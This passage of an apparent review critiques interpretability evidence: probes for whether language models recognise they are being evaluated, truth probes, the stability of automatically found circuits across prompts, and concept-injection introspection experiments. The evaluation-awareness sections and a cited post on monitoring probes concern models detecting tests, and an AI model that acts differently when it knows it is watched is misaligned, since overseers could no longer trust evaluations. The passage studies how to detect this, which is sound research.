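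These results seem to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues, whose random directions had an AUROC of only 0.517, but the two controls were different. Nguyen and colleagues tested random directions only at the layer, out of 80, where the real direction did best. Noël also chose the best layer for the control, and counted the classes as separated whichever class scored higher. Multiple-choice questions and user requests differ in so many respects that a random direction will usually pick up some of the difference. A fair control has to use every selection step applied to the real direction.

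A model that fails to beat the control may still have a representation of being tested, but this score, on these prompts, can't be used to distinguish such a representation from a response to format. Noël found much the same for refusal. Across 11 combinations of a model and a concept (refusal or evaluation awareness), only three beat the control by two standard deviations. The test is less informative for refusal because the AUROCs were already close to 1 and had little room to exceed the control.

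### What the reanalysis leaves standing

Noël applied checks of this kind to the published claims, with these results:

| Published claim | As published | After the check | Noël's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises with size (Chaudhary and colleagues) | r = +0.600 | r = +0.561 | Survives |
| The best layer moves with size (Manek) | From late layers to early ones | Resampling the prompts moves the best layer across 26% of the layers at the median, and up to 83% | Not identified |
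| The score of Qwen2.5-7B (Manek) | 0.190 | Control scores of 0.203 and 0.220 | Not identified |
| The sign of the trend with size | Positive in one paper, negative in the other | 21 pairs of framings positive, 15 negative | Effect of wording |

The claim that survived was tested least strictly. For Chaudhary and colleagues' models, Noël subtracted only the gain expected from picking the best of many layers. That gain was 30% of a typical score and hardly changed with model size, so subtracting it could not change the trend much. The content-free control would have been a stricter test, but it requires rerunning models with up to 70 billion parameters, and nobody has done so. Even if all 15 models were independent, the 95% interval around the correlation of +0.561 would run from 0.07 to 0.83.

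Manek considers the finding about the best layer the most important. In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer was late in small models and earlier in the largest ones. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and at earlier layers. Noël objects that the curve of AUROC against layer is nearly flat at the top, so a slightly different set of prompts can move the peak.

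"Not identified" may be too harsh a label for Qwen, where the peak moved from 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model to 2% of the way through the 14-billion-parameter one. That shift is much larger than the median movement of 26%, and in some models every resample gave the same best layer. Judging whether the shift is real would require the distribution for each model rather than a median.

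A simpler reason to doubt that the early peaks have anything to do with awareness is that activations at position 0.021 are recorded before the model has combined any words. Manek numbers layers from 1 and records the activations entering each layer. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 48 layers, so 0.021 is the first layer, and the activations entering it are the embeddings, fixed vectors that depend only on which token is present. At the answer letter, the two versions of a question differ only in having "A" or "B", so the direction can only be the difference between the embeddings of those two letters. Averaging the projection onto that direction over a prompt amounts to a weighted word count. If the code follows the paper's definitions, the AUROC of 0.75 in that layer comes from vocabulary alone, which fits what Noël found with the word classifier.

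Manek also tested whether Qwen's odd scores came from contamination. Given the first 60% of a scoring question, none of the 11 models could reproduce the rest, and Qwen did no better than the other families. Contamination should also raise a model's score under any framing, but in Noël's experiment the small Qwen models outscored the large ones in half of the 36 pairs. Neither result rules out contamination, but together they weaken the case for excluding Qwen.

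Two of the released files contain scores by layer and by prompt with rows and columns swapped relative to the other files, and the number of layers they imply doesn't match the models they name. The published figure can be reproduced only by reading the files as they are, and swapping the axes back changes the sign of the trend with size. Noël doesn't say which of the two studies the files belong to and takes no position on which order was intended. If they are from Chaudhary and colleagues, the verdict "survives" depends on which order is correct. Noël contacted both groups, and neither appears to have replied in public.

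Both groups released enough data for someone else to find these problems, which most studies of this kind do not do.

### Format or context?

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested the format explanation directly. Devbunova trained an ordinary probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from user requests of matching length. A language model then rewrote the user requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options, while keeping their content. If the probe had learned to recognise a testing context, it should still have classified the rewritten requests as deployment.

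Devbunova also trained a second probe on a mixed set in which format no longer gave away the label. It contained both kinds of user requests, the benchmark questions, and the opening lines of dialogues from a test of conversational reasoning, which stood in for tests in a casual format. The table shows how often each probe answered "evaluation":

| Training | Benchmark questions | Dialogue openings | User requests | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
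|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired (format varied) | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe's predictions tracked the format almost perfectly. Tone did not affect them, since rewriting the requests in a formal academic style without changing their structure left the rate at about 0%. The results were similar in every layer that Devbunova reports.

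The 94.5% also depended on whether the prompts contained answers. In a first version, the rewriting model had mistakenly filled in answers to some of the rewritten questions, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of them as evaluations. Removing the answers raised the rate to about 94%.

It is debatable whether 94.5% is an error rate, because a person who saw only a user's question with four answer options would probably call it a test question. But the result does show that this probe can't recognise a test that looks like ordinary conversation, which is the kind safety researchers most want to build.

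The 7.2% is weaker evidence that paired training isolates the context. All the deployment prompts in the mixed set came from one collection of user chats, and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection. Devbunova also tested the paired probe on held-out prompts of the same four kinds it was trained on, but tested the ordinary probe on kinds that were not in its training data. If the split put a user's request in the training data and its rewritten version in the test data, the comparison would favour the paired probe even more. A fairer test would apply both probes to prompts from new sources, in both formats.

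Two forum posts report opposite results. According to *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a direction in the same Llama model kept an AUROC of about 0.81 under new framings with matched formats, which suggests that some directions respond to more than layout. *Probing is not enough* describes a probe for whether a model registers that it is being monitored. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the author removed a single tag from the prompts, while removing a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference.

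In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the most recent models of any study in this section. They built directions from 16 pairs of short framings, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six models (7 to 49 billion parameters), the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. They scored the directions on user chats and on questions from a benchmark about honesty, so the two classes again came from different sources. Random directions did worse, which is evidence against a difference that any direction would pick up, but the built directions may still have separated the classes by format.

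Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the probe predicts what a model writes. For 1,000 benchmark prompts, they compared the probe's score with another model's rating of whether the response mentioned being tested. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. The responses seldom mentioned being tested, which limits how strong any correlation could be.

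Manek asked the models whether each of the 400 prompts came from an evaluation. The smallest Llama had the highest probe AUROC, 0.87, but it gave a usable answer for only 60% of the prompts and got 51% of those right, where guessing would give 50%. Gemma 2 2B, with a probe AUROC of 0.76, got 77% right. A probe score that changes with the framing and matches neither what models write nor what they answer is poor evidence about which model is more aware of being tested, even though a model may represent a distinction without being able to report it.

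### Earlier trouble with truth probes

Researchers had met the same difficulty a few years earlier, when they tried to tell from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation, on the theory that a direction representing truth would do this.

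Many other properties of the prompts can have this effect. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "banana" to some prompts and "shed" to others. The method tended to find a direction that separated the prompts by the added word instead of by the answer. When the prompts mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the method could find that opinion instead of the truth.

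Probes trained with labels had a related weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on statements containing "not". The probes often did no better than chance, and sometimes did worse.

Later work partly explained this failure and found a remedy. Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that probes transfer better if the training data include statements together with their opposites. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found two directions in the activations. One separates true from false statements in general, while the other also separates them but with the opposite sign when a statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on plain statements learns a mixture of the two, so it fails on negated ones. By including both kinds of statement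 in the training data, researchers could isolate the general direction and use it on its own.

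## Do circuits stay the same when the prompts change?

Circuits, like probe directions, are computed from averages over prompts. A circuit search keeps the edges with the largest average effects, so a different contrast set can give a different circuit even if the model does the task the same way.

### From edge effects to a circuit

Researchers measure an edge's exact effect on a prompt by patching in activations from a corrupted prompt, for example one with a different name, and recording how much the model's output changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so doing this for every edge on every prompt is slow. Most automatic methods instead use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once from gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each activation changes. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the corrupted prompt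 and the original.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much these effects vary from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was about 0.5 for exact effects and above 1 for the EAP estimates, so the estimates vary more, relative to their mean, than the exact effects they approximate.

Averaging over n prompts divides this variation by √n. Suppose one edge has a true average effect of 1.00 and another 0.95, and the cutoff falls between them. With 100 prompts, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and independent errors, the search ranks the weaker edge higher and keeps the wrong one 23% of the time. With a coefficient of 1, it does so 36% of the time. With 10,000 prompts this would almost never happen, so using more prompts of the same kind fixes this sort of instability.

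A few such swaps lower the Jaccard index noticeably. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 18, the index is 18/22, or 0.82. In general, two circuits of equal size with an index of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges.

### Redrawn, new and paraphrased prompts

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. They used the indirect-object task, subject-verb agreement, and a task called Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. They then varied the prompts in three ways. They redrew an existing dataset with replacement, generated new datasets with a program, and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits:

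| Task and model | Redrawn | Newly generated | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
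| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

If two circuits were the same size, an index of 0.561 would mean that they share 72% of their edges, and 0.799 would mean 89%. The three averages cover different tasks. On the five rows that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Oddly, redrawing old prompts with replacement changes a circuit more than generating new ones. The duplicates in a redrawn dataset can't explain the gap. If σ is the standard deviation of an edge's effect between prompts, the difference between the averages from two fresh datasets of n prompts has variance 2σ²/n. For two redrawn datasets of the same size, the variance is almost exactly the same. Redrawing should therefore change which edges near the cutoff are included about as much as new data would.

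A more likely cause is that the prompts came from different sources. Méloux and colleagues redrew a dataset from an earlier paper but generated the new datasets themselves. On the indirect-object task, the circuits from redrawn data disagreed with the full Llama model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new data. The circuit from the old dataset without redrawing disagreed on 65%, so the poor circuits on this task came from using the old dataset rather than from redrawing it.

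On the agreement task, where both sources gave Llama circuits of similar quality, the overlaps were much closer (0.66 and 0.80). But on Greater-Than, the overlaps differed widely even though the circuits had similar error rates, so the source is at most part of the explanation. Larger generated datasets would have the same effect. Either way, 0.561 is not a clean estimate of how much random variation in the choice of prompts changes a circuit.

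GPT-2 small gets a perfect score on agreement because, under most settings, its circuit has only one edge. The search stops only when it has found a complete path from input to output, so that edge must link the input directly to the output, bypassing every layer. This circuit explains almost nothing about how the model handles grammar, even though it is perfectly stable.

### A steadier way to score edges

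Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG combines its steps. Write a₀, a₁, …, a_K for the value of an activation at successive steps from the corrupted prompt to the original, and g₀, g₁, … for the gradients there. The two scores are

EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1}),

where CEAP is their own method. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step.

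Suppose an activation moves by 1, 8 and 1 units in three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. It changes the output by 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, which is its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 10 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 6.7. Another activation that moves one unit per step with a gradient of 1 changes the output by 3, and both methods score it 3. EAP-IG therefore ranks the two in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP never produces this error when the contributions of different branches add up. The proof is only a guide for real networks, where later layers combine these contributions in more complicated ways.

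To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues drew four datasets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They did this for three tasks in four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across datasets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues searched for each template's circuit separately, so the gain in stability is within a template.

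### Different templates, different circuits

Circuits for single agreement prompts in GPT-2 small hardly overlap between two groups of templates. Wu and colleagues gave these circuits about the same number of edges, enough to bring the average gap between circuit and model below 20%.

In one pair of prompts whose circuits overlap little, the first prompt is "The senators like to watch television shows and", which needs a plural verb. The second is "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular one (as in "The teachers the parent knows"). Their circuits have 712 and 754 edges and an index of 0.126, so they share about 164 edges, ten times as many as two random circuits of those sizes would share.

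Wu and colleagues then ran each prompt with the other's circuit. On the second prompt, the correct verb form led by 0.12 in probability with the full model, but the wrong form led by 0.22 with the first prompt's circuit. On the first prompt, the second prompt's circuit only reduced the correct form's lead from 0.35 to 0.26. A circuit can therefore carry over in one direction and fail in the other, which a symmetric measure like the Jaccard index can't capture. Wu and colleagues picked this single pair to illustrate the danger, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

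The agreement templates also differ in more than wording. In "The teachers from the parents", the verb has to match the first noun, and in "The teachers that the parent", the next verb has to match the second. A model could solve the second template by copying the number of the nearest noun, but the first requires it to look further back. Someone might reasonably call these two tasks, but Wu and colleagues reply that a person can handle all the templates with one rule, so a model that needs several circuits is using redundant algorithms. They conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because nobody can list all the templates.

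That conclusion depends on how much the circuits differ, which varies by task. On Greater-Than, the nine "templates" use the same sentence and seem to differ only in the tens digit of the starting year. Their circuits vary smoothly instead of forming separate groups.

Wu and colleagues also studied how small models trained on Python code close a string with the matching quotation mark. In a standard model of this kind, circuits from different templates had an average index of 0.37, so they shared about half their edges. Two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03.

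They used the code models to test whether training could make a model rely on one circuit per task. Some of these models were sparse, with nearly all their weights set to zero. Earlier work had found that sparsity shrinks task circuits. A sparse model with a similar test loss to the standard one had an overlap index of 0.31 across templates, so it still did not rely on a single circuit for the task. Among the sparse models, overlap across templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on this task as the number of nonzero weights fell. But overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, perhaps because a smaller network has to reuse its parts across tasks.

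Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar result with a different search method. They found that the indirect-object task has no single circuit, because the model uses different mechanisms for different templates. They propose describing circuits for families of similar prompts instead of whole tasks. Wu and colleagues agree with the finding but are more pessimistic about what it implies, because there is not yet a principled way to tell in advance which family a new template belongs to.

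### Can paraphrases leave a circuit unchanged?

Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 under paraphrasing, which seems to contradict these results. Part of the explanation is that they did not paraphrase their agreement prompts, and agreement is where Wu and colleagues found nearly disjoint circuits. The agreement prompts in the Méloux study also all used a single template, "The [noun]".

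This can't be the whole explanation, because both groups studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and their results still differed. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.89 under paraphrasing, but Wu and colleagues found circuits that depended on the template.

Both results can be true because one group found a circuit for each dataset and the other found a circuit for each prompt. Suppose templates of type A use 100 edges, templates of type B use 100 different ones, and each edge has an effect of 1 on its own type and 0 on the other. If 60% of the prompts are of type A, the A edges average 0.6 and the B edges 0.4, so a search that keeps the top 100 edges returns the A edges. Any other dataset with the same mixture gives the same circuit, so the index between the two circuits is 1. Circuits found for single prompts would have an index of 0 whenever the two prompts were of different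 types.

In this example, raising the share of type A from 60% to 100% leaves the circuit unchanged, but lowering it from 60% to 40% replaces every edge. We therefore learn little about how the circuit would change under another mixture by measuring overlap between datasets with the same mixture of templates.

Much also depends on what counts as a paraphrase, and Méloux and colleagues don't explain how they made theirs. Swapping a few words while keeping the order of the names would probably change a circuit less than switching between Wu and colleagues' templates. Méloux and colleagues' indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small also has only 20 edges at their standard settings, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed up to 6,000 for the same task. A small circuit may include only the few edges that all templates need. Separating these explanations would require running both analyses on the same paraphrases,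 with one circuit for each template and one for the mixture.

### Faithfulness on single prompts

Even with a fixed circuit, faithfulness varies greatly between prompts. Faithfulness is usually the change in the circuit's output divided by the change in the full model's output when the original prompt replaces the corrupted one. A perfect circuit scores 1, and Wu and colleagues call the distance from 1 unfaithfulness. It reached about 20 on one agreement prompt, although the circuit scored well on most prompts from the same template.

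They found that such extreme values usually occur on prompts where the full model's own effect is close to zero, so that a small absolute error becomes a huge ratio. How researchers average then matters a great deal. In this invented example, the circuit is off by 0.05 on every prompt:

| Prompt | Effect in the full model | Effect in the circuit | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
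| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 5.0 |

The last column averages 1.7, which makes the circuit look useless. Adding up the effects before dividing gives 0.96/1.01, an unfaithfulness of 0.05. Without the third prompt, the average would fall from 1.7 to 0.1, while the figure from the summed effects would rise only from 0.05 to 0.1.

Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the circuit's and the full model's effects across prompts before taking their ratio, partly because circuit searches also average the raw effects. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% for the indirect-object circuit the same way. This method makes the overall ratio less sensitive to a few odd prompts, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If the full model's effect is 0.5 on each of two templates and the circuit's is 0.8 on one and 0.2 on the other, the ratio of sums is 1, even though the circuit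 fits neither template. Reporting the ratio separately for each template would reveal the mismatch.

### Prompts compared with other choices

Researchers also have to choose a search method, a way of disabling edges, a metric and a circuit size. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who make different but reasonable choices would reach the same conclusion. Mahale was motivated by European Union rules that require providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work.

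Mahale analysed GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task using 15,840 combinations of options that other researchers had published, with the analysis specified in advance. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. Two analyses chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, in the late layers.

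To see which choices cause the disagreement, Mahale compared only analyses that agreed on one of them:

| Choice held constant | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric used to evaluate the circuit | 59.4% |
| Way of disabling edges | 70.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
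| Random draw of prompts | 73.1% |

Very little of the 73.2% comes from prompts. Holding the prompt variant constant removes 0.8 points, and holding the random draw constant removes 0.1. The type of corrupted prompt, which is also a choice of prompts, accounts for another 2.2 points, while the metric accounts for 13.8.

But the experiment varied prompts very little, with only two prompt variants and five random draws. The other choices also cause so much disagreement that prompts can add little more. If half of all pairs share a prompt variant, pairs with different variants disagree about 74% of the time, compared with 72.3% for pairs with the same one. A researcher with a settled method needs to know how often the claim changes when only the prompts change, and neither figure measures that. That rate might be high even if prompts barely affect the figures in the table.

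Much of the disagreement also concerns the size of the circuit. When claims name only the layers and only circuits of equal size are compared, the disagreement rate falls to 27.1%. Random circuits disagree 38.2% of the time on the same test, so the circuits found by the searches agree more often than random ones, though the difference is smaller than one would hope. Mahale prominently reports these qualifications and the study's restriction to one model and one task.

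Méloux and colleagues' results also suggest that analytic settings matter more than modest changes to the prompts. They tried seven combinations of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each resulting circuit with a median one. For Greater-Than, the index ranged from 0.09 to 1. Yet six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so faithfulness was not a basis for preferring any of those six.

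Mahale cites Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026), who changed the input statistics while keeping the task the same, and found structurally different circuits that did the same thing. If this is common, low overlap between circuits exaggerates how much the explanation changes.

Mahale argues that it doesn't apply here, because two circuits were right or wrong on the same examples hardly more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. This evidence is persuasive for the small circuits, which answered only about half the examples correctly, but weaker for the largest, which answered about 95% correctly. Two circuits that accurate could use the same method on almost every prompt but make their few errors on different prompts, and kappa would still be close to zero.

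### Evidence that circuits carry over

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested whether the known indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small still works on prompt variants where it should fail, rather than searching for a new circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit's algorithm as finding the name that appears only once, which should fail when both names are repeated. The circuit worked surprisingly well on these variants. The model reused all of the circuit's components and only added some edges leading into them.

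Those additions count as a change when comparing edges but not when comparing attention heads. This difference may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. A researcher choosing which heads to study can accept a looser standard than one who plans to disable particular edges.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, they replaced its answer with the correct one and used EAP-IG to find the components behind the change in confidence. They did this on three question datasets and compared the ten highest-scoring components from each.

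In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eight of the ten were the same in all three datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, seven were the same in all three, and any two datasets shared eight. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nine of the ten were the same in the two datasets that Zhao and colleagues compared. They infer that overconfidence has a stable mechanism inside each model.

These figures are encouraging but not directly comparable with the Jaccard indices above. Two top-ten lists that share eight components have an index of 8/12, or 0.67, and components are much coarser units than edges. Nearly all of the Qwen components are MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) from the last 12 layers. On two of the datasets, PopQA and MMLU, eight of those 12 blocks made each top ten, and seven were the same on both. Picking eight of the 12 at random for each dataset would give an average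 overlap of 5.3, and an overlap of at least seven about 7% of the time. Late layers feed almost directly into the output, so they may rank high for many tasks. Running the same search on an unrelated question with a numerical answer would show how much of the overlap is specific to confidence.

The three datasets also vary the questions more than the situation. In each one, the model answers a question and then states its confidence as a number. Zhao and colleagues used only the wrong answers for which inserting the correct answer sharply reduced the model's confidence. This is a sensible way to isolate a mechanism, but it selects similar cases. The result is good evidence that the circuit carries over to other factual questions under this procedure, but weaker evidence about overconfidence expressed in words or in a longer conversation.

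Although edges vary between circuits, different analyses seem to select them from a small common pool, and a few edges appear under almost any choice of settings. Méloux and colleagues changed many settings at once in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Of these, 94 were in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most frequent edge was in 92%.

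Some newer methods report only this stable part. *Certified Circuits* repeats a search on random subsets of the data and keeps the components whose inclusion provably wouldn't change if a limited number of examples were edited. *CIRCUS* takes the results of one run, prunes them with many different settings, and keeps the edges that survive every setting. Both remove parts of the circuit that were included only because of chance or an arbitrary cutoff.

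Neither method shows whether a circuit would stay the same on a template that was never in the data. A limit of, say, five edited examples doesn't cover a new template that changes every prompt, and trying different cutoffs on one run doesn't change the prompts. In the example with types A and B, a dataset with 90% type A prompts would return the A edges on almost every subset and at every cutoff that admits no more than 100 edges. The A edges would then count as stable under both methods, even though none of them would matter on a type B prompt.

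## Do success rates of interventions hold on other prompts?

Many papers report how often an intervention works. Replications often change the wording, items, model and definition of success all at once, so a different result doesn't show that the prompts were responsible.

### Concept injection in Claude

In Lindsey's detection experiment, the injection starts just before the question and continues through the model's reply. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and injection strength. The 20% rate for Opus 4.1 is from its best combination.

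Ten successes in 50 trials give a Wilson interval of 11% to 33%. Picking the best of many combinations tends to inflate the success rate. The inflation is probably small here, because two of the four strengths did about equally well, and the same layer also did best when Lindsey tested whether the model can tell an injected concept from text.

The false alarm rate also depends on the question. It was zero with the main prompt, but when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model said yes on 20% of trials without injection and on 42% with it. Counting yes answers would give an effect of 22 percentage points, but Lindsey looked for signs of introspection in the replies and found them in only 2 of 50. He lists the small number of templates as the first limitation of his study and says that the choice of prompt may matter a lot.

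One of his other results did hold when the prompt was reworded. He asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how strongly their activations represented that word. The representation was stronger when the prompt told the model to think about the word than when it told the model not to. He got very similar results when he replaced the instruction with an incentive ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded"). This result compares two conditions within a model, so it can hold even if the strength of the representation varies with the wording.

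### Yes answers and starting confidence

In the forum post *Introspection or entropy?*, Sridharan proposes a simpler explanation for the detections. Injection may lower a model's confidence in whatever answer it would otherwise give. A model that would normally answer no would then sometimes answer yes, and it would name the injected concept because the injection is still active.

To test this, Sridharan injected 50 concepts into 14 open models from five families, at seven layers and five strengths. The models had to answer the detection question with only YES or NO. As a control, they also answered factual questions whose correct answer is no, such as "Is the Earth flat?". For each question, Sridharan measured

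L = logit of YES − logit of NO

before and after injection. The more negative L was at the start, the more it tended to rise, for detection questions and factual ones alike.

Lindsey had used a similar control and found no increase in yes answers to 20 unrelated questions. But he counted answers, and a large change in L can leave the answers almost unchanged. Suppose that injection halves L on every question:

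| L before | Chance of YES | L after | Chance of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | −4 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 12% | −1 | 27% |

L rises four times as much in the first row as in the second, but the chance of a yes rises by less than 2 percentage points in the first row, compared with 15 in the second.

Whether this could explain the 20% for Opus 4.1 depends on how sure the model was before injection. Suppose it had a 1% chance of saying yes to the detection question without injection, so that L was −4.6. Injection would have to shrink L to 30% of its size to raise that chance to 20%. The same shrinkage would raise the chance of a yes to a factual question with L = −12 to only 2.7%, which a small control experiment could easily miss. But half of Lindsey's control questions were about the model itself, such as "Do you get tired?", and a model may be less sure of those. If L for any of them also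 started near −4.6, the model should have said yes to that question about 20% of the time under injection. Publishing L for each control question would largely settle this.

Sridharan also calculated how much more L rose on the detection question than on the factual ones. This difference varied widely between models, averaging +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, +3.27 for a small Llama, −2.79 for an OLMo model and −2.83 for a larger Qwen. The average over all models was +0.013, with a 95% interval of −0.138 to +0.163, which could be mistaken for precise evidence that there is no difference.

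Those four values alone imply a standard deviation between models of at least 1.8. If we treat the 14 models as a sample, the interval around their average must extend at least 1.06 each way, about seven times as far as the published one. The published interval therefore can't include the uncertainty from the choice of models. Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the average, so an average near zero doesn't mean that the individual models show no effect. Because the detection question had only one wording, part of the disagreement between models could come from differences in how they respond to that wording (a template-by-model interaction).

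The mismatch test is stronger evidence because it keeps the question the same. Sridharan asked each model whether it detected a thought about, for example, oceans, and injected either "oceans" or one of the five least similar concepts. The starting value of L is identical in both cases, so it can't explain a difference. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer yes when the injected concept matched the question. The models may have reacted to the injection without identifying the concept. However, the question contains the word "oceans", which puts the concept into the activations in both cases and could hide a small difference.

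Sridharan then reversed the questions, asking "Was this a control trial?" and "Is the Earth round?". If injection simply favoured yes, answers to the question about the Earth should have moved further towards yes. If it reduced confidence, they should have moved towards no, as they did in several models. Other models behaved differently. For example, injection made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more inclined to say that nothing had been injected. Sridharan reports that most of these irregularities disappear once one accounts for each question's starting value, but suspects that models also differ in how they interpret the reversed detection question.

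### Changing the model but not the question

In a separate attempt to repeat the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a researcher kept Lindsey's detection question and found no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. The researcher used only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths and with two versions of the surrounding prompt.

The 400 trials cover only two concepts, with only 80 trials at any one strength, so the Wilson interval of 0% to 1%, which assumes independent trials, is too narrow. If a fifth of all concepts always worked on Llama and the rest never did, two concepts drawn at random would both fail 64% of the time, however often the researcher repeated them. The two concepts tested had both worked on Claude, so their failure on Llama is somewhat more informative than the failure of two random concepts. It is good evidence that Claude's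 results on these concepts don't carry over to every large chat model, but poor evidence that Llama's success rate over many concepts is near zero.

The result also depended on the definition of success, which required the model to report the injection, name the concept and stay coherent. Llama didn't do all three at any strength. At low strengths it wrote coherent text but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept reliably but wrote nonsense. The researcher had also compressed the model's weights to fit the available hardware, which may have made the model more fragile.

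In Opus 4.1, the success rate was about 20%, 18% or 4% depending on the question, with most of the procedure held constant. On the same question, the rate was 20% in Opus 4.1 and zero in Llama, but the concepts and software also differed. Sridharan changed both the models and the form of the answer. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of the prompt, and it covers one model with 50 trials per question.

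Both re-examinations are forum posts without peer review, but there is some other evidence from open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect an anomaly without identifying its content, which agrees with the mismatch test. Macar and colleagues (2026) found internal features that inhibit reports of an injection, and suppressing those features raised the detection rate. A low rate may therefore mean that a model detects injections but doesn't report them, and another prompt might make it report them more often.

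### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method for reading from a model's activations which words it is disposed to say, either next or later. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output of a function changes with each input. For each layer, they compute

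J = average of (change in final-layer activations / change in this layer's activations)

over 1,000 prompts and many positions in each. They multiply a layer's activations by J and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns final-layer activations into a score for every token. This also gives each token its own direction in that layer.

They used these directions to change which concept a model represented internally. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word isn't in the prompt. When they swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6.

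The 1,000 prompts are the contrast set, and the lens hardly depends on how many there are. According to tests in the paper, ten prompts work almost as well. The success rates rest on much smaller scoring sets. The paper plots Wilson intervals for the experiment with 90 prompts and states the other rates below without intervals. Applying the Wilson formula to all of them gives:

| Intervention | Trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
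|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the unspoken concept, Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 54% | 40% to 67% |
| The same, Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| The same, Opus 4.5 | 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| Swap only the part of a concept that the lens captures | 90 | 61% | 51% to 71% |
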